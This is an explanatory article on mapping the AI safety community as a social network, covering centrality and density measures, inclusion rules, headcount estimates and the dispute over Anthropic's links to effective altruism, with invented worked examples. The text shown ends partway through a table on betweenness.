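# Network maps of the AI safety community: deciding who is included and handling unrecorded personal ties

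## What a network map of AI safety measures

A network map of AI safety is a diagram and underlying dataset showing the people and organisations working to prevent harm from advanced artificial intelligence, and the connections among them. Each person or organisation is a node, and each recorded connection between two nodes, such as a joint paper, a grant, a board seat or a marriage, is a tie. Mapmakers mostly rely on formal ties, which leave a public record. Some people use these maps to argue that AI safety is a single tightly knit group, an accusation made publicly in 2026, while others use them to argue that it is several separate groups.

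Taken literally, the claim that AI safety is "one network" cannot be false. Borgatti and Halgin (2011), in *On Network Theory*, point out that the researcher creates a network by choosing a set of nodes and a type of tie, and that a network, unlike a group, has no natural boundary and need not be connected. By this definition, all the dentists in Ohio form one network if the chosen tie is having shared an office. Anyone making the claim about AI safety must therefore mean something narrower. They may mean that everyone can reach everyone else through some chain of ties, that most pairs have a direct tie, that the same few people are central to it, or that insiders deal mainly with insiders. A field can have one of these properties and lack another, so the right measurement depends on which one is meant.

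### The measures

Freeman (1978), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, worked from a star-shaped network of five points, in which the middle point is connected to each of the other four and there are no other connections. A co-authorship map would have this shape if a supervisor had written one paper with each of four students and no two students had written together.

| Term | Meaning | In the five-person star |
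|---|---|---|
| Density | Ties present divided by the pairs that could have one: 2E/(N(N−1)) for E ties and N nodes | 2×4/(5×4) = 0.4 |
| Degree | The number of ties a node has | 4 for the supervisor, 1 for each student |
| Betweenness centrality | The share of shortest paths between other nodes that run through a given node | 1 for the supervisor, 0 for each student |
| Eigenvector centrality | A score that counts a node's ties for more when they lead to high-scoring nodes | The supervisor's score is twice a student's |
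| Giant component | The largest set of nodes that can all reach one another through ties | All five people |
| Ego network | A network that starts from one node and adds the nodes with ties to it | A student's ego network has two people in it |
| Null model | A randomised version of a network, for seeing what a measure would show by chance | Four ties dropped at random on five people form a star in 5 of 210 arrangements |

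When two nodes have several equally short routes between them, Freeman's betweenness measure gives partial credit to a node that lies on only some of those routes. For every pair of other nodes i and j, node k gets g_ij(k)/g_ij, where g_ij is the number of shortest paths between i and j and g_ij(k) is the number of those that pass through k. Adding up the credits and dividing by (N−1)(N−2)/2, the number of pairs of other nodes, gives a share between 0 and 1. In eigenvector centrality, each node's score is proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores, so a researcher with three ties to well-connected lab heads outranks one with three ties to students who have no other ties.

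The null model, which shows what randomly placed ties would produce, is the easiest of these to skip, but skipping it can make a chance pattern look meaningful. If four ties are placed at random among five people, all five can reach one another in 125 of the 210 possible arrangements, or about 60%. One person is tied to all four others in only about 2%.

Large networks can be mostly connected with an even smaller share of their possible ties. The S&P 1,500 is a list of large, mid-sized and small publicly traded American companies. In 2016, the average firm on it shared a director with only four others, according to *Network Data* (2019), which gives a density of about 0.3%. Yet over 80% of the firms were linked, directly or through other firms, in one giant component.

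A network can have nearly everyone in a single component and still be sparse. *What holds AI safety together?*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a group of social science PhD students, maps the co-authorship ties among 1,815 people who wrote 200 AI safety papers. Over 95% of them fell into a single component, which the students took to suggest a "generally densely connected community". But about 1,700 ties would be enough to connect that many people, out of 1.6 million possible pairs, a density of 0.1%. The real density must be higher, because a joint paper ties each co-author to all the others, but the size of the component doesn't show how much higher.

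### How shared membership becomes a tie

Most ties on these maps are inferred from shared memberships rather than observed directly. The records list who wrote each paper or sits on each board, and the mapmaker draws a tie between every pair of members, so a group of n people yields n(n−1)/2 ties. A three-author paper gives 3 ties, a ten-person board gives 45, and a 100-author paper gives 4,950, as many as 1,650 three-author papers with no pair of authors in common.

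The supervisor and four students from the earlier example wrote four two-author papers, which gave a density of 0.4 and an obvious hub. If all five had instead written a single paper together, the map would show ten ties and a density of 1. It would have no hub, because everyone would be directly tied to everyone else.

Latapy, Magnien and Del Vecchio (2018), in *Basic Notions for the Analysis of Large Affiliation Networks / Bipartite Graphs*, converted 1.47 million film appearances in a database into 15 million ties between actors. They warn that the conversion alone may make a network look dense or clustered. *Triadic closure in two-mode networks* (2010) contrasts a phone call, which creates one tie at a time, with joining a board, which ties a new director to all its members at once.

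Company boards show how badly this can mislead. Clustering is the chance that two people who both have a tie to a third person also have a tie to each other. Among the directors of 914 of the Fortune 1000 companies in 1999, it was 0.588, almost the same as the 0.590 that *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications* calculates for boards filled at random, with each director's number of seats and each board's size unchanged. The apparent closeness of the directors came entirely from converting shared board seats into ties. The data did show a different elite pattern, in which directors with many seats tended to sit alongside others with many seats. Among scientists, clustering was higher than chance would produce, at 0.452 against 0.192 in physics and 0.088 against 0.042 in biomedicine, perhaps because scientists introduce their collaborators to one another.

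Some mapmakers try to limit the influence of papers with many authors by giving their ties less weight. The PhD students set the weight of each tie at 1/√(n−1) for a paper with n authors, and credit the formula to the physicist Mark Newman. *Triadic closure in two-mode networks* gives Newman's weight as 1/(n−1), with no square root. Under 1/(n−1), every author gets a total weight of 1 from each co-written paper, however many people signed it. With the square root, an author on a two-person paper still gets 1, but an author on a 101-person paper gets 10. Density is a plain count, so the weights don't affect it.

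All of this assumes that everyone in a group knows everyone else in it, which *Why social networks are different from other types of networks* states explicitly for directors on a board. The assumption seems safe enough for a board of eight, but it clearly isn't for a paper with 100 authors.

### Who might be on the map

Before doing any of these calculations, mapmakers need a boundary rule that determines which people or organisations the network includes. AI safety maps draw on four populations, and mapmakers differ over which to include.

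Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out, by evidence and argument, how to do the most good with money and careers. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that about 1,850 people answered the movement's 2024 survey. AI risk is one of the movement's causes, but effective altruists polled for *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* generally rated it as less promising than some of the others. A list of effective altruists is therefore not a list of people in AI safety.

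Rationalists are the community around LessWrong, a forum about clear reasoning. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was among the first to warn that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Nobody has a stable count of rationalists. *2022 Survey Results* lists turnouts of 3,083 people in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 186 in 2022, but these differences reflect who ran the survey and how hard they promoted it at least as much as the size of the community. *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) specifically asked readers who doubt that they are rationalists to take part.

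Academic researchers are a much larger group. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 9,634 authors whose relevant papers matched safety keywords and no ethics keywords, though some of them work at companies. Only 1,233 had two or more papers in the collection. The group is also international. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research*, 58% of the most-cited safety articles had American authors, 20% had Chinese authors and 15% had European authors. Many of these researchers have presumably never attended an effective altruism meetup.

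Safety staff at AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind study and test their employers' models, and some of their work never becomes public.

One person can belong to all four populations, such as a doctoral student who posts on LessWrong, gives to charities on effective altruist advice and then takes a job at Anthropic. It is hard to say how much the populations overlap overall, partly because papers list an author's university or company but not any movement they belong to. Co-authorship data therefore show moves between academia and industry well, but learning how many company safety staff are effective altruists means asking them or finding somewhere they have said so.

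### Dense, central, closed

People who call AI safety one network usually conflate three claims: that the group is dense, that certain people or funders are central to it, and that it is closed to outsiders.

Density is the right measure for the first claim, but it means little without a comparison. A density of 1% would be tiny for a village but might be huge for a scientific field. The comparison can be either with a null model that keeps the sizes of the papers and boards or with another field of similar size, mapped by the same rules.

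Different measures of centrality can rank the same organisation differently. In *What holds AI safety together?*, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers, but they ranked well below elite universities, which took the top places for eigenvector centrality. A writer could use the same 200 papers to call Anthropic central or peripheral. If a mapmaker starts from a funder's list of grants, the result is that funder's ego network, in which the funder is tied to every other node because of how the nodes were chosen.

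The conversion gives a betweenness score of zero to anyone with only one paper on the map, because all of that person's co-authors already have direct ties to one another. The same is true of the 79% of Fortune 1000 directors who sat on a single board. The most striking finding in the students' map is that authors with more than one affiliation across their papers make up under 10% of the network but over 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness. Part of this pattern is automatic, because an author needs at least two papers both to have different affiliations on different papers and to score above zero. The two figures also appear to conflict, since 60% of the top quarter of all authors would already be 15% of the network. Presumably the percentile leaves out the authors who scored zero.

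The usual measure for the third claim is homophily, the tendency of ties to join nodes of the same kind, measured as the share of ties that do so. The map must include some outsiders for this to work, so a map of only safety papers is not enough. Roytburg and Miller included AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as biased systems, and found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties stayed within one category. Group sizes also affect this share. If 90% of the nodes belonged to one group, random ties would stay within a group 82% of the time. To account for this, Roytburg and Miller compared their figure with two null models, one that shuffled the safety and ethics labels among authors and another that rewired the ties while keeping each author's degree. The real figure was well above chance in both.

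The result is still partly circular, because each author's label comes from keywords in the same papers that create the ties. This makes co-authors more likely to share a label, an effect that neither null model reproduces. The network also leaves out most of safety researchers' joint work with ordinary machine learning researchers, because Roytburg and Miller kept only the 6,442 of 102,329 conference papers that concerned safety or ethics. Their result is decent evidence of a gap between safety and ethics, but it provides little evidence about whether safety researchers keep apart from computer science at large. It can't show whether newcomers can get in, which would require comparing the same network at different dates.

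Even a map that showed all three would not establish that these people coordinate, or that the central ones steer the rest. Freeman called betweenness an index of "potential for control", which describes a person's position but not how they use it. Borgatti and Halgin treat sitting on the same board as a proxy for a social tie, so even the relationship is partly a guess.

Economists have studied the corporate version of this question for years. Bill Campbell, a Silicon Valley executive, sat on the boards of both Intuit and Apple. Intuit paid its first cash dividend in late 2011, and a few quarters later Apple resumed its own after 17 years without one. Campbell may have brought the idea to Apple, or the two companies may have chosen the same director because they were already alike. In the second case, the tie results from the similarity and doesn't explain it. Shi (2025), in *Shared Directors,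 Shared Decisions*, used retirement ages to separate the two possibilities. Many boards make directors leave at around 72, which breaks the tie between two companies for a reason unrelated to their plans. If companies copy each other less after the tie ends, the shared director had some influence on their decisions.

The companies did copy each other less, but the effects were small. A shared director raised the likelihood of copying by between 0.27% and 1.07% for four kinds of decision, and had no statistically detectable effect on four others. About 79% of listed American companies had shared a director with another at some point in three decades, so these ties were common but each had little effect. A shared director may well matter more at a small charity, since one person on a board of four has more say than one on a board of ten. Neither of the AI safety maps described here includes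 a test of this kind, so they can't show whether two organisations with a director in common influenced each other or simply agreed from the start.

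## Choosing a rule for who counts

An analysis from September 2025 put the number of people working on AI safety at about 1,100. Roytburg and Miller's keyword search found 9,634 safety authors. The figures differ because the analysis counted staff at organisations known for safety work, while the search counted people who had written papers. Maps built on these two lists would be very different even before anyone added ties.

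### Realist and nominalist rules

*The Boundary Specification Problem in Network Analysis* (Laumann, Marsden and Prensky, 1983) divides boundary rules into two kinds. Under a realist rule, a person belongs if the group's members consider them part of it. Under a nominalist rule, the researcher sets the boundary to suit the research question. A realist map of rationalists would include whoever rationalists recognise as one of their own. A nominalist map might include everyone who posted on LessWrong ten times last year, even if some of them don't consider themselves rationalists.

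Realist rules only work for a group with a shared sense of membership. Effective altruists more or less have one, but it is weaker in AI safety. For example, a professor who studies why image classifiers fail in bad weather may never have considered whether she belongs to the field.

A nominalist rule makes no claim about who members think belongs, so it can't misdescribe their view, but it can still be wrong for the question. Laumann and colleagues argued that network data are valid only when the boundary fits the social system under study. Someone asking whether a small circle controls AI safety grants needs a map that includes both grantmakers and rejected applicants. Even a carefully compiled list of paper authors will miss many of both.

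Marin and Wellman (2009), in *Social Network Analysis*, describe three approaches to finding a network's members, using researchers who study heart disease as an example. A position approach includes people who hold a particular post, such as the staff of hospital cardiology departments. An event approach includes people who took part in particular events, such as everyone who attended at least two cardiology conferences in the past three years. A relation approach starts with a few people who clearly belong, perhaps people who have published in a leading cardiology journal, then adds their co-authors, those people's co-authors, and so on.

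Many studies combine approaches, and the result depends heavily on whether people must meet every criterion or only one. For example, requiring both a cardiology post and conference attendance gives a much smaller group than accepting either one.

In *Studying Networks in Complex Problem Domains*, Nowell, Velez and colleagues (2018) wrote about fields with less clear boundaries than cardiology, which at least has departments and professional associations. For these fields, the 1983 scheme lists the options but gives little help in choosing among them. Drawing on three network studies, they argue that each approach brings out some features of a field and plays down others. The features they name are formal structures, isolates (nodes with no ties), disconnected subgroups and how long ties last. The mapmaker should therefore work out which of these the question depends on and choose the approach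 that keeps them visible.

This advice rules out some maps of AI safety. A relation approach adds people only through ties, so it can't find someone with no ties, and if it starts in Berkeley it may never reach a group in Beijing whose members write only with one another. That makes it about the worst choice for learning whether AI safety is one group or several, which requires finding disconnected subgroups. A position approach would find the Beijing group if it was on the list of employers, but would miss people who work informally. An event approach does poorly at capturing how long people have been involved, since it treats someone who went to one workshop like someone who has spent ten years in the field.

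### Six rules applied to AI safety

| Rule | Whom it adds | Whom it drops | Question it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-identification | Supporters with no job or paper in the field | People who do the work but avoid the label | What members of a movement think and do | People drop the label when its reputation falls |
| Employment at listed organisations (position) | Managers, recruiters and accountants | Most academics, freelancers, staff of unlisted organisations | How many jobs the field has | The list-maker hasn't heard of an organisation |
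| Publications matching a definition (event) | Academics with no link to any movement | Grantmakers, policy staff, company researchers who don't publish | Who produces the research | The definition is too broad or too narrow |
| Grants from a given funder (relation) | Students and tiny projects that no list of employers includes | People whose pay comes from companies or governments | Where the funder's money went | Someone uses the map to show that the funder is central |
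| Forum or conference participation (event) | Hobbyists, journalists and critics | People who never post or travel | Who takes part in the public discussion | One comment counts for as much as ten years of posts |
| Referral from known members (relation) | People who leave no public record | Anyone the first few people don't know | Whom insiders recognise | The first few people all come from one circle |

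Only self-identification is inherently realist. Referral can be realist if the interviewer asks each person who else belongs, but it becomes nominalist if the question is more definite, such as who commented on a draft in the past year. Answers to the more definite question are easier to check, and it is easier for two people to answer it in the same way.

The easiest way to improve a referral map is to start it in several places that have no obvious connection, such as a Berkeley nonprofit, a London government institute, a Beijing university and a computer science department unfamiliar with effective altruism. If the chains of referrals meet, the mapmaker learns that these groups are connected, but if they never do, the groups may be separate or the interviewer may have stopped too early.

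Event rules need a threshold, and any threshold produces odd cases. MATS, a fellowship that trains new safety researchers, reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, so a map that included all of them would also include the 20% who did not. Restricting the map to staff of listed organisations excludes those people, but it also excludes a fellow who finished last month and is still applying for jobs.

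Publication rules have a similar problem with people who have written only one AI safety paper, and they also depend on which papers the mapmaker collected. Grant rules include some people who don't work on AI safety, because funders that pay for AI safety often pay for other work too. A map of everyone funded by one foundation could include malaria researchers, for example.

### How many people work on AI safety

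| What the count includes | Result |
|---|---|
| Full-time-equivalent staff at listed organisations, 2022 | About 400 |
| The same, 2025 | About 1,100 |
| Researchers with an "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar, 2025 | Over 300 |
| Authors of the 200 papers in *What holds AI safety together?* | 1,815 |
| Authors of conference papers matching safety keywords, 2020–2025 | 9,634 |
| The same, with at least two papers in the collection | 1,233 |

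The figure in the last row is close to the 2025 staff count only by coincidence. The staff count includes accountants and leaves out most professors, while the last row does the reverse, so the two lists may have few names in common.

The 2025 analysis has a technical list of 70 organisations with 645 staff, 620 of them at organisations that were still active. Its non-technical list, which covers policy, forecasting and advocacy, has 45 organisations with 489 staff. The author found the organisations with Google searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many people worked there. For organisations that also do other work, the author guessed what fraction of the staff worked on safety.

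Some of the guesses were too high. The analysis gave the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, 25 people, but a researcher there replied that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant, which would reduce the count to about six. Apart Research, a safety research organisation, appears twice on the technical list, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in another. A map built from that list would show it as two nodes, so mapmakers need to check for duplicates before calculating anything.

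But the omissions probably matter more. The non-technical list gives OpenAI and Google DeepMind ten people each and leaves out Anthropic, which certainly has policy staff. Few Chinese institutes appear, and university centres for "responsible AI" are mostly absent. A few professors are listed with their research groups, but many who do similar work are left out. An academic pointed out to the author that the total in effect measures people at AI safety organisations, and the author agreed. Someone who calls herself a language model researcher and spends half her week on safety is not counted.

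Using these lists to judge how much the AI companies matter requires particular care. Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together have 90 people on the technical list, about 14% of it, but this share depends almost entirely on how the author decided which company employees were doing safety work.

The growth figures have a related problem. In 2022 the same author believed that fewer than 50 people had been doing technical safety research in 2016. By 2025 the estimate for 2016 had risen to over 100, so the author must have found people the earlier count had missed. Some of the rise from 400 to 1,100 therefore reflects a more complete list, and the 2025 figure will probably look low in a few years for the same reason. The number of researchers using the Google Scholar tag grew even faster, from 45 in 2022 to over 300. But adding a tag takes a few seconds, and many of those people may have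 been studying AI governance before they called it that.

More recent estimates use different rules again, so they don't settle the matter. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) looked at how AI companies staff safety roles and concluded that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. According to the wiki page *Safety Research & Resources*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours puts the number working on major AI risks at "several thousand people" once researchers at large companies and universities are included. The two estimates differ by roughly a factor of ten, but both could be right because they count different groups.

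Counting people by what their jobs involve, regardless of employer, would avoid some of these problems. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, did this for the American AI development workforce. It defined an AI development job as one that needs specialised skills and contributes directly to building AI systems, then trained a classifier to recognise such jobs in advertisements posted between January 2010 and February 2026. The classifier found about 1.6 million advertisements, and CSET used a separate set of employee profiles to estimate how many people held such jobs. A similar classifier for safety work could find people at companies that list-makers would not think to include. It would still miss doctoral students, and somebody would have to decide which jobs count as safety.

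None of these totals can be used directly as the number of nodes on a map of people. Two half-time researchers count as one full-time equivalent but two nodes, and most of the lists contain no names.

### The dispute over Anthropic

Self-identification can cause a lot of trouble as a rule for inclusion, although it seems the fairest because nobody gets a label they reject. A dispute that began in 2025 is an example. In a *Wired* article about Anthropic, company president Daniela Amodei said of effective altruism, "I don't identify with that terminology." She also said that she was not an expert on it and thought the term a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, an early employee and philosopher, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that it was "not a theme of the organization".

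Within days, a pseudonymous forum user objected in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (burner2, 2025). burner2 accepted that the two were free not to identify with effective altruism (EA), but called it dishonest to suggest that the company had no strong ties to it. Most of the evidence in the post is public. Askell and Dario Amodei (the chief executive and Daniela's brother) were among the first 70 people to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to donate a share of one's income. Three of the movement's largest funders invested early in Anthropic. The chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on the trust that can exercise significant control over the company.

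The post also mentioned Daniela Amodei's marriage to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities by how much good a donation does. The marriage is relevant to one of Anthropic's hiring decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that the company hired Karnofsky in January 2025 to help craft its safety strategy and did not announce the hire.

Several replies defended the two women. One commenter argued that they were declining to identify with a social community, and that people can want to use evidence to do good without belonging to it. The pledges were more than ten years old, and at least one other early signatory had since given up on the movement. The same commenter said that a charity with Catholic donors isn't necessarily Catholic. Another noted that Askell still displays her pledge on her website, which she would be unlikely to do if she wanted to hide it. A third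 responded to the complaint that Amodei must know plenty about effective altruism, saying that people don't become experts by marrying one.

The critics answered that the statements could all be literally true and still mislead. A reader who knew nothing about Anthropic might imagine a company like Google, where an employee occasionally meets an effective altruist. An Anthropic employee who does identify with the movement described the company as far more EA-flavoured than almost any other large company, but far less so than the movement's own organisations. The same employee thought the quotes were misleading in isolation, but had some sympathy for anyone whose words a journalist might take out of context.

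The employee's answer is the most useful one for a mapmaker because it doesn't force a yes or no. Marin and Wellman warn against treating group membership as all or nothing, since people in any group differ in how committed they are and how far others recognise them as members.

Amodei was describing herself, while Askell was describing Anthropic. A mapmaker who took Askell's remark as a denial that she is an effective altruist would be treating a statement about the organisation as a statement about her.

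The date of a statement matters as well. Shultz (2026) points out in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that the couple's 2017 wedding website called them "both excited about effective altruism". Forum users disagreed about whether it was fair to cite a wedding website. Amodei may have changed her mind, the term may have changed its meaning for her, or the company may have wanted some distance to protect its reputation. A map can't show which explanation is right, but it can record that she expressed enthusiasm in 2017 and declined the label in 2025, without assigning a motive.

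By 2026 the argument had reached the White House. A memo by an adviser to President Trump, which Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, obtained that September, named both Amodeis among the people who built the effective altruist network, and called their ties "The Anthropic knot". Dario Amodei is a good test case, because the choice of rule alone decides whether he is an effective altruist:

- **Self-identification** leaves him out. In 2023 he said he was not an effective altruist, though "very sympathetic to a lot of it", and eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that he now denies any link.
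- **Position** leaves him out too, if the rule requires a current post at one of the movement's organisations.
- **Event** brings him in, because he signed the pledge and wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog in 2010.
- **Relation** brings him in through his sister's husband.

None of this affects whether he belongs on a map of AI safety, since he runs Anthropic and would qualify under almost any rule. It does affect his label, and therefore any measure of homophily. If he is relabeled as an effective altruist, each of his ties to other effective altruists changes from a tie between groups to a tie within one. He has so many ties that this could noticeably change the result.

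Some rules are too broad to exclude anyone. Shultz writes that Anthropic's newly rich employees include open effective altruists, others "hiding in plain sight" and others who are at least curious. This may be fair commentary, but it is useless as a boundary rule, because an employee who denies being an effective altruist can still be counted as "hiding in plain sight".

### People who call themselves "EA-adjacent"

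Other people besides the Amodeis avoid the label. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist and donor, and was later convicted of fraud. An essay written soon after the *Wired* article argued that people who had happily called themselves effective altruists before the collapse began to call themselves "EA-adjacent" afterwards. Its author thought the shift came from something like trauma and made people look evasive about facts anyone could check.

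Readers gave other reasons for avoiding the label "effective altruist". One had stopped using it before FTX collapsed, out of disappointment with the movement's leaders. Another recalled that plenty of people in Britain who worked on the movement's causes had avoided the label before 2020, partly because some members had long described effective altruism as a question rather than an identity. Some wanted to look impartial, much as a baseball commentator might not mention being a Yankees fan. Another suggested that Anthropic's staff disagree with the many effective altruists who think nobody should be building such powerful AI. One who joined well after FTX collapsed agreed with most of the principles but had decided never to use the label in public, because outsiders would associate it with reading a lot of blog posts and not with charity.

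A single "adjacent" category would combine former members, discreet current members, and sympathisers who never joined. Their ties to the movement probably differ a lot, since a former member may have close colleagues from ten years in it and a sympathiser may have none.

The people who avoid the label are also unlikely to be a random sample. Someone who runs a company or advises a government has more to lose from the label than a student does, and probably has more ties. If so, a map based on self-identification will tend to leave out the best-connected people and make the movement look smaller and less influential than it is. A survey that the movement runs itself can have the opposite bias, because the most committed members are the most likely to respond.

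Several narrow questions work better than one broad one. A survey can ask whether people have ever called themselves effective altruists and when, whether they went to one of the movement's conferences in the past two years, and whether one of its funders has paid them. If the mapmaker has only public records, a label like "signed the Giving What We Can pledge" is safer than "effective altruist" because it records a fact that the person made public. Calling someone an effective altruist from those records is the mapmaker's opinion, and the person may reasonably object to it.

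### When the rule produces the finding

Suppose a mapmaker builds a foundation's ego network from its list of grants. If there are 100 grantees and they have no other ties, the foundation has a betweenness centrality of 1, and everyone can reach everyone else within two steps. The mapmaker reports that the foundation holds the field together.

The map includes people because of their tie to the foundation, so it can't be evidence that the foundation connects them. The foundation was certain to appear in the middle before the mapmaker collected any data. Someone who mailed a dollar to each of 100 strangers from the phone book would get the same pattern, with themselves in the middle.

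The same thing happens less visibly under other rules. A referral map that starts from a single person always has one component, because each person added is tied to someone already on the map. If a map includes everyone who attended a conference and counts attending it together as a tie, its density is 1 regardless of the attendees' other relationships. A map of people who call themselves effective altruists can't show that AI safety consists of effective altruists, because it leaves out everyone else.

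Circularity can also be partial, which makes it harder to spot. The 2025 analysis credits someone from MATS with sharing data on AI safety organisations. This is a sensible source for a head count, because people who run a training programme know the field well. But organisations close to MATS may have been more likely to be listed, so a map built from the list could exaggerate how central MATS is. Lists taken from a funder's website or a movement's job board carry the same risk.

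A quick way to check a grant map is to delete the foundation and see what remains. In the example, that leaves 100 grantees with no links between them. If 70 of them still formed one connected group through joint papers, the map would show structure that the inclusion rule didn't create. Even then, the foundation might have paid for those papers or introduced the authors, so the mapmaker would want to compare the grantees with similar researchers it never funded.

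It is better to choose the nodes by a rule that doesn't mention the foundation. For example, a mapmaker could include everyone who published at least two safety papers in the past three years, then look up who funded the work. The foundation might turn out to have funded 5% of these people or 60%, because the rule doesn't determine the share in advance.

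## How the boundary changes density and centrality

Two mapmakers can study the same community, record every tie correctly and still report densities of 0.30 and 0.07 because they include different people. In an invented example, the community has 100 people: 20 staff of effective altruist nonprofits and funders (EA staff), 20 rationalists, 20 safety staff at AI companies (lab staff) and 40 academics. For simplicity, each person belongs to only one group, though real groups overlap.

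The table gives the number of ties within and between the groups, out of the number possible, with the density in brackets. All the numbers are invented.

| | EA staff | Rationalists | Lab staff | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA staff | 57 of 190 (0.30) | 40 of 400 (0.10) | 40 of 400 (0.10) | 8 of 800 (0.01) |
| Rationalists | | 57 of 190 (0.30) | 20 of 400 (0.05) | 8 of 800 (0.01) |
| Lab staff | | | 57 of 190 (0.30) | 40 of 800 (0.05) |
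| Academics | | | | 39 of 780 (0.05) |

### The same ties on four maps

A mapmaker might start with the EA staff and add one group at a time. Mean degree, the average number of ties per person, is twice the number of ties divided by the number of people.

| Who is on the map | People | Ties | Possible pairs | Density | Mean degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA staff | 20 | 57 | 190 | 0.30 | 5.7 |
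| EA staff and rationalists | 40 | 154 | 780 | 0.20 | 7.7 |
| EA staff, rationalists and lab staff | 60 | 271 | 1,770 | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| All four groups | 100 | 366 | 4,950 | 0.07 | 7.3 |

Density falls by three-quarters from the first row to the last, although nobody has lost a tie. Both figures are arithmetically correct, but someone could publish only the first to make AI safety look like a clique, or only the last to make it look like a loose collection of strangers.

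Over the first three rows, mean degree rises while density falls, so the map looks sparser even though the people on it have more ties on average. Mean degree drops in the last row only because the 40 academics have about 3.4 ties each. The other three groups all gain ties when the academics are added.

Widening a map can raise its density. A map of the academics alone has a density of 0.05, and adding the lab staff raises it to 0.08 because lab staff have many ties to one another. This combined map has 60 people, the same number as the map of EA staff, rationalists and lab staff, but is only half as dense. Density therefore depends on which people the mapmaker includes as well as how many.

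The boundary can change which group looks best connected. On the 60-person map without academics, EA staff average 9.7 ties each and lab staff average 8.7. Adding the academics raises the average to 10.7 for lab staff but only 10.1 for EA staff, because lab staff have 40 ties to academics and EA staff have eight.

### Why larger maps tend to have lower densities

The number of possible pairs, N(N−1)/2, grows roughly with the square of the number of people, N. Doubling the group from 20 to 40 people raises the number of pairs from 190 to 780, just over four times as many. To keep the density at 0.30, each person would need, on average, about twice as many ties as before. In a group of 100, the average would have to be about 30 ties.

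Most people have time to keep up only a limited number of ties. Friedkin (1981), in *The development of structure in random networks*, worked out how a limit of M ties per person affects density. A group of N people can then have at most M×N/2 ties, because each tie belongs to two people. Dividing by the number of pairs gives a maximum density of M/(N−1), which shrinks as the group grows.

Friedkin mentions another researcher's impression that city dwellers can stay in direct and regular contact with about 30 people. If that applied to AI safety, a contact map of the roughly 1,100 staff in the 2025 count could not have a density above 2.7%. For Roytburg and Miller's 9,634 safety authors, the limit would be 0.3%. A density of 2.7% would mean that all the staff's regular contacts worked in AI safety, though a reader might take it as a sign that people in the field barely know one another. Co-authorship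 maps can exceed these limits because some papers have many authors.

A large network can also stay mostly connected at a density that would leave a small one fragmented. Friedkin simulated groups of 20, 40 and 60 people, adding ties at random and checking how many pairs could reach each other through some chain of ties. At a density of 0.04, only 5% of pairs could reach each other in the groups of 20, compared with 77% in the groups of 60. That density means about eight ties among 20 people, or fewer than one each on average, but about 71 ties among 60 people, or more than two each. The percentages are rough because they are averages of only five or ten runs, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

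In these random networks, the share of connected pairs starts to climb quickly once people have about one tie each on average. That corresponds to a density of about 0.05 in a group of 20, but less than 0.001 in a group of 1,100. A whole field with a density of 0.01 may well therefore hold together better than a small nonprofit with a density of 0.05.

The number of people a researcher asks about can change density even when the underlying social circles are alike. In *Collecting a large number of alters in egocentric network research*, González-Casado, Cruzado Rey and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 298 volunteers from a mostly student panel in Madrid to three versions of a survey. The versions asked for exactly 30 acquaintances, at least 20, or as many as the volunteer liked, up to 45. Each volunteer then reported whether each pair of people they had named knew each other.

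Volunteers who could choose how many people to name typically named about 17 or 18, and their networks were generally denser than those of volunteers who had to name 30. The groups were assigned at random, so it is unlikely that one simply had closer-knit friends. González-Casado and colleagues attribute the difference to network size, but who was named may also have contributed, since the volunteers who chose how many to name listed a larger share of relatives and close friends. A mapmaker who begins with the best-known names in AI safety could also get a denser network, because well-known people in a field often know one another.

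The textbook chapter *Basic Graph Metrics* recommends density for comparing networks that have the same number of nodes and the same kind of tie. This is sensible, but such a comparison can still miss a split within a network. Suppose eight people form two groups of four friends, with everyone tied to everyone else in their own group and no ties between the groups. Overall density is 12/28, or 0.43, which is higher than on any of the four maps above, yet 16 of the 28 pairs have no path connecting them.

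Friedkin concluded that density is not a generally useful indicator of a network's structure, and preferred to measure the structure directly. That seems right for judging whether AI safety is one group or several. The share of pairs of people who can reach each other through the network, and the number of steps it takes, are more relevant to that question.

### How one more person changes betweenness

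Betweenness can change even more abruptly than density. In another invented example, a funder, F, has ties to three grantees, X, Y and Z, who have no ties to one another. The grantees form three pairs, and the only route between the members of each pair runs through F. F therefore has a betweenness of 3/3, or 1.0, the highest possible score.

The mapmaker then learns of a professor, P, who taught all three grantees and has a tie to each of them. Adding P raises the number of pairs that F could stand between from three to six:

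- **X–Y, X–Z and Y–Z** now have two equally short routes each, one through F and one through P. F gets half a credit for each pair, or 1.5 in total.
- **P–X, P–Y and P–Z** have direct ties, so F gets no credit for them.

F's betweenness is now 1.5/6, or 0.25, although its ties to its three grantees haven't changed. P also scores 0.25. The grantees' scores rise from 0 to 0.06 because F and P have no direct tie, and each grantee is on one of the three shortest routes between F and P.

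F's score fell partly because P offers an alternative route and partly because the score is divided by the number of pairs, which is higher in a larger map. Changing P's ties shows how much each cause contributes.

| P has ties to | F's credits | F's betweenness |
|---|---|---|
| F only | 6 of 6 | 1.0 |
| X only | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
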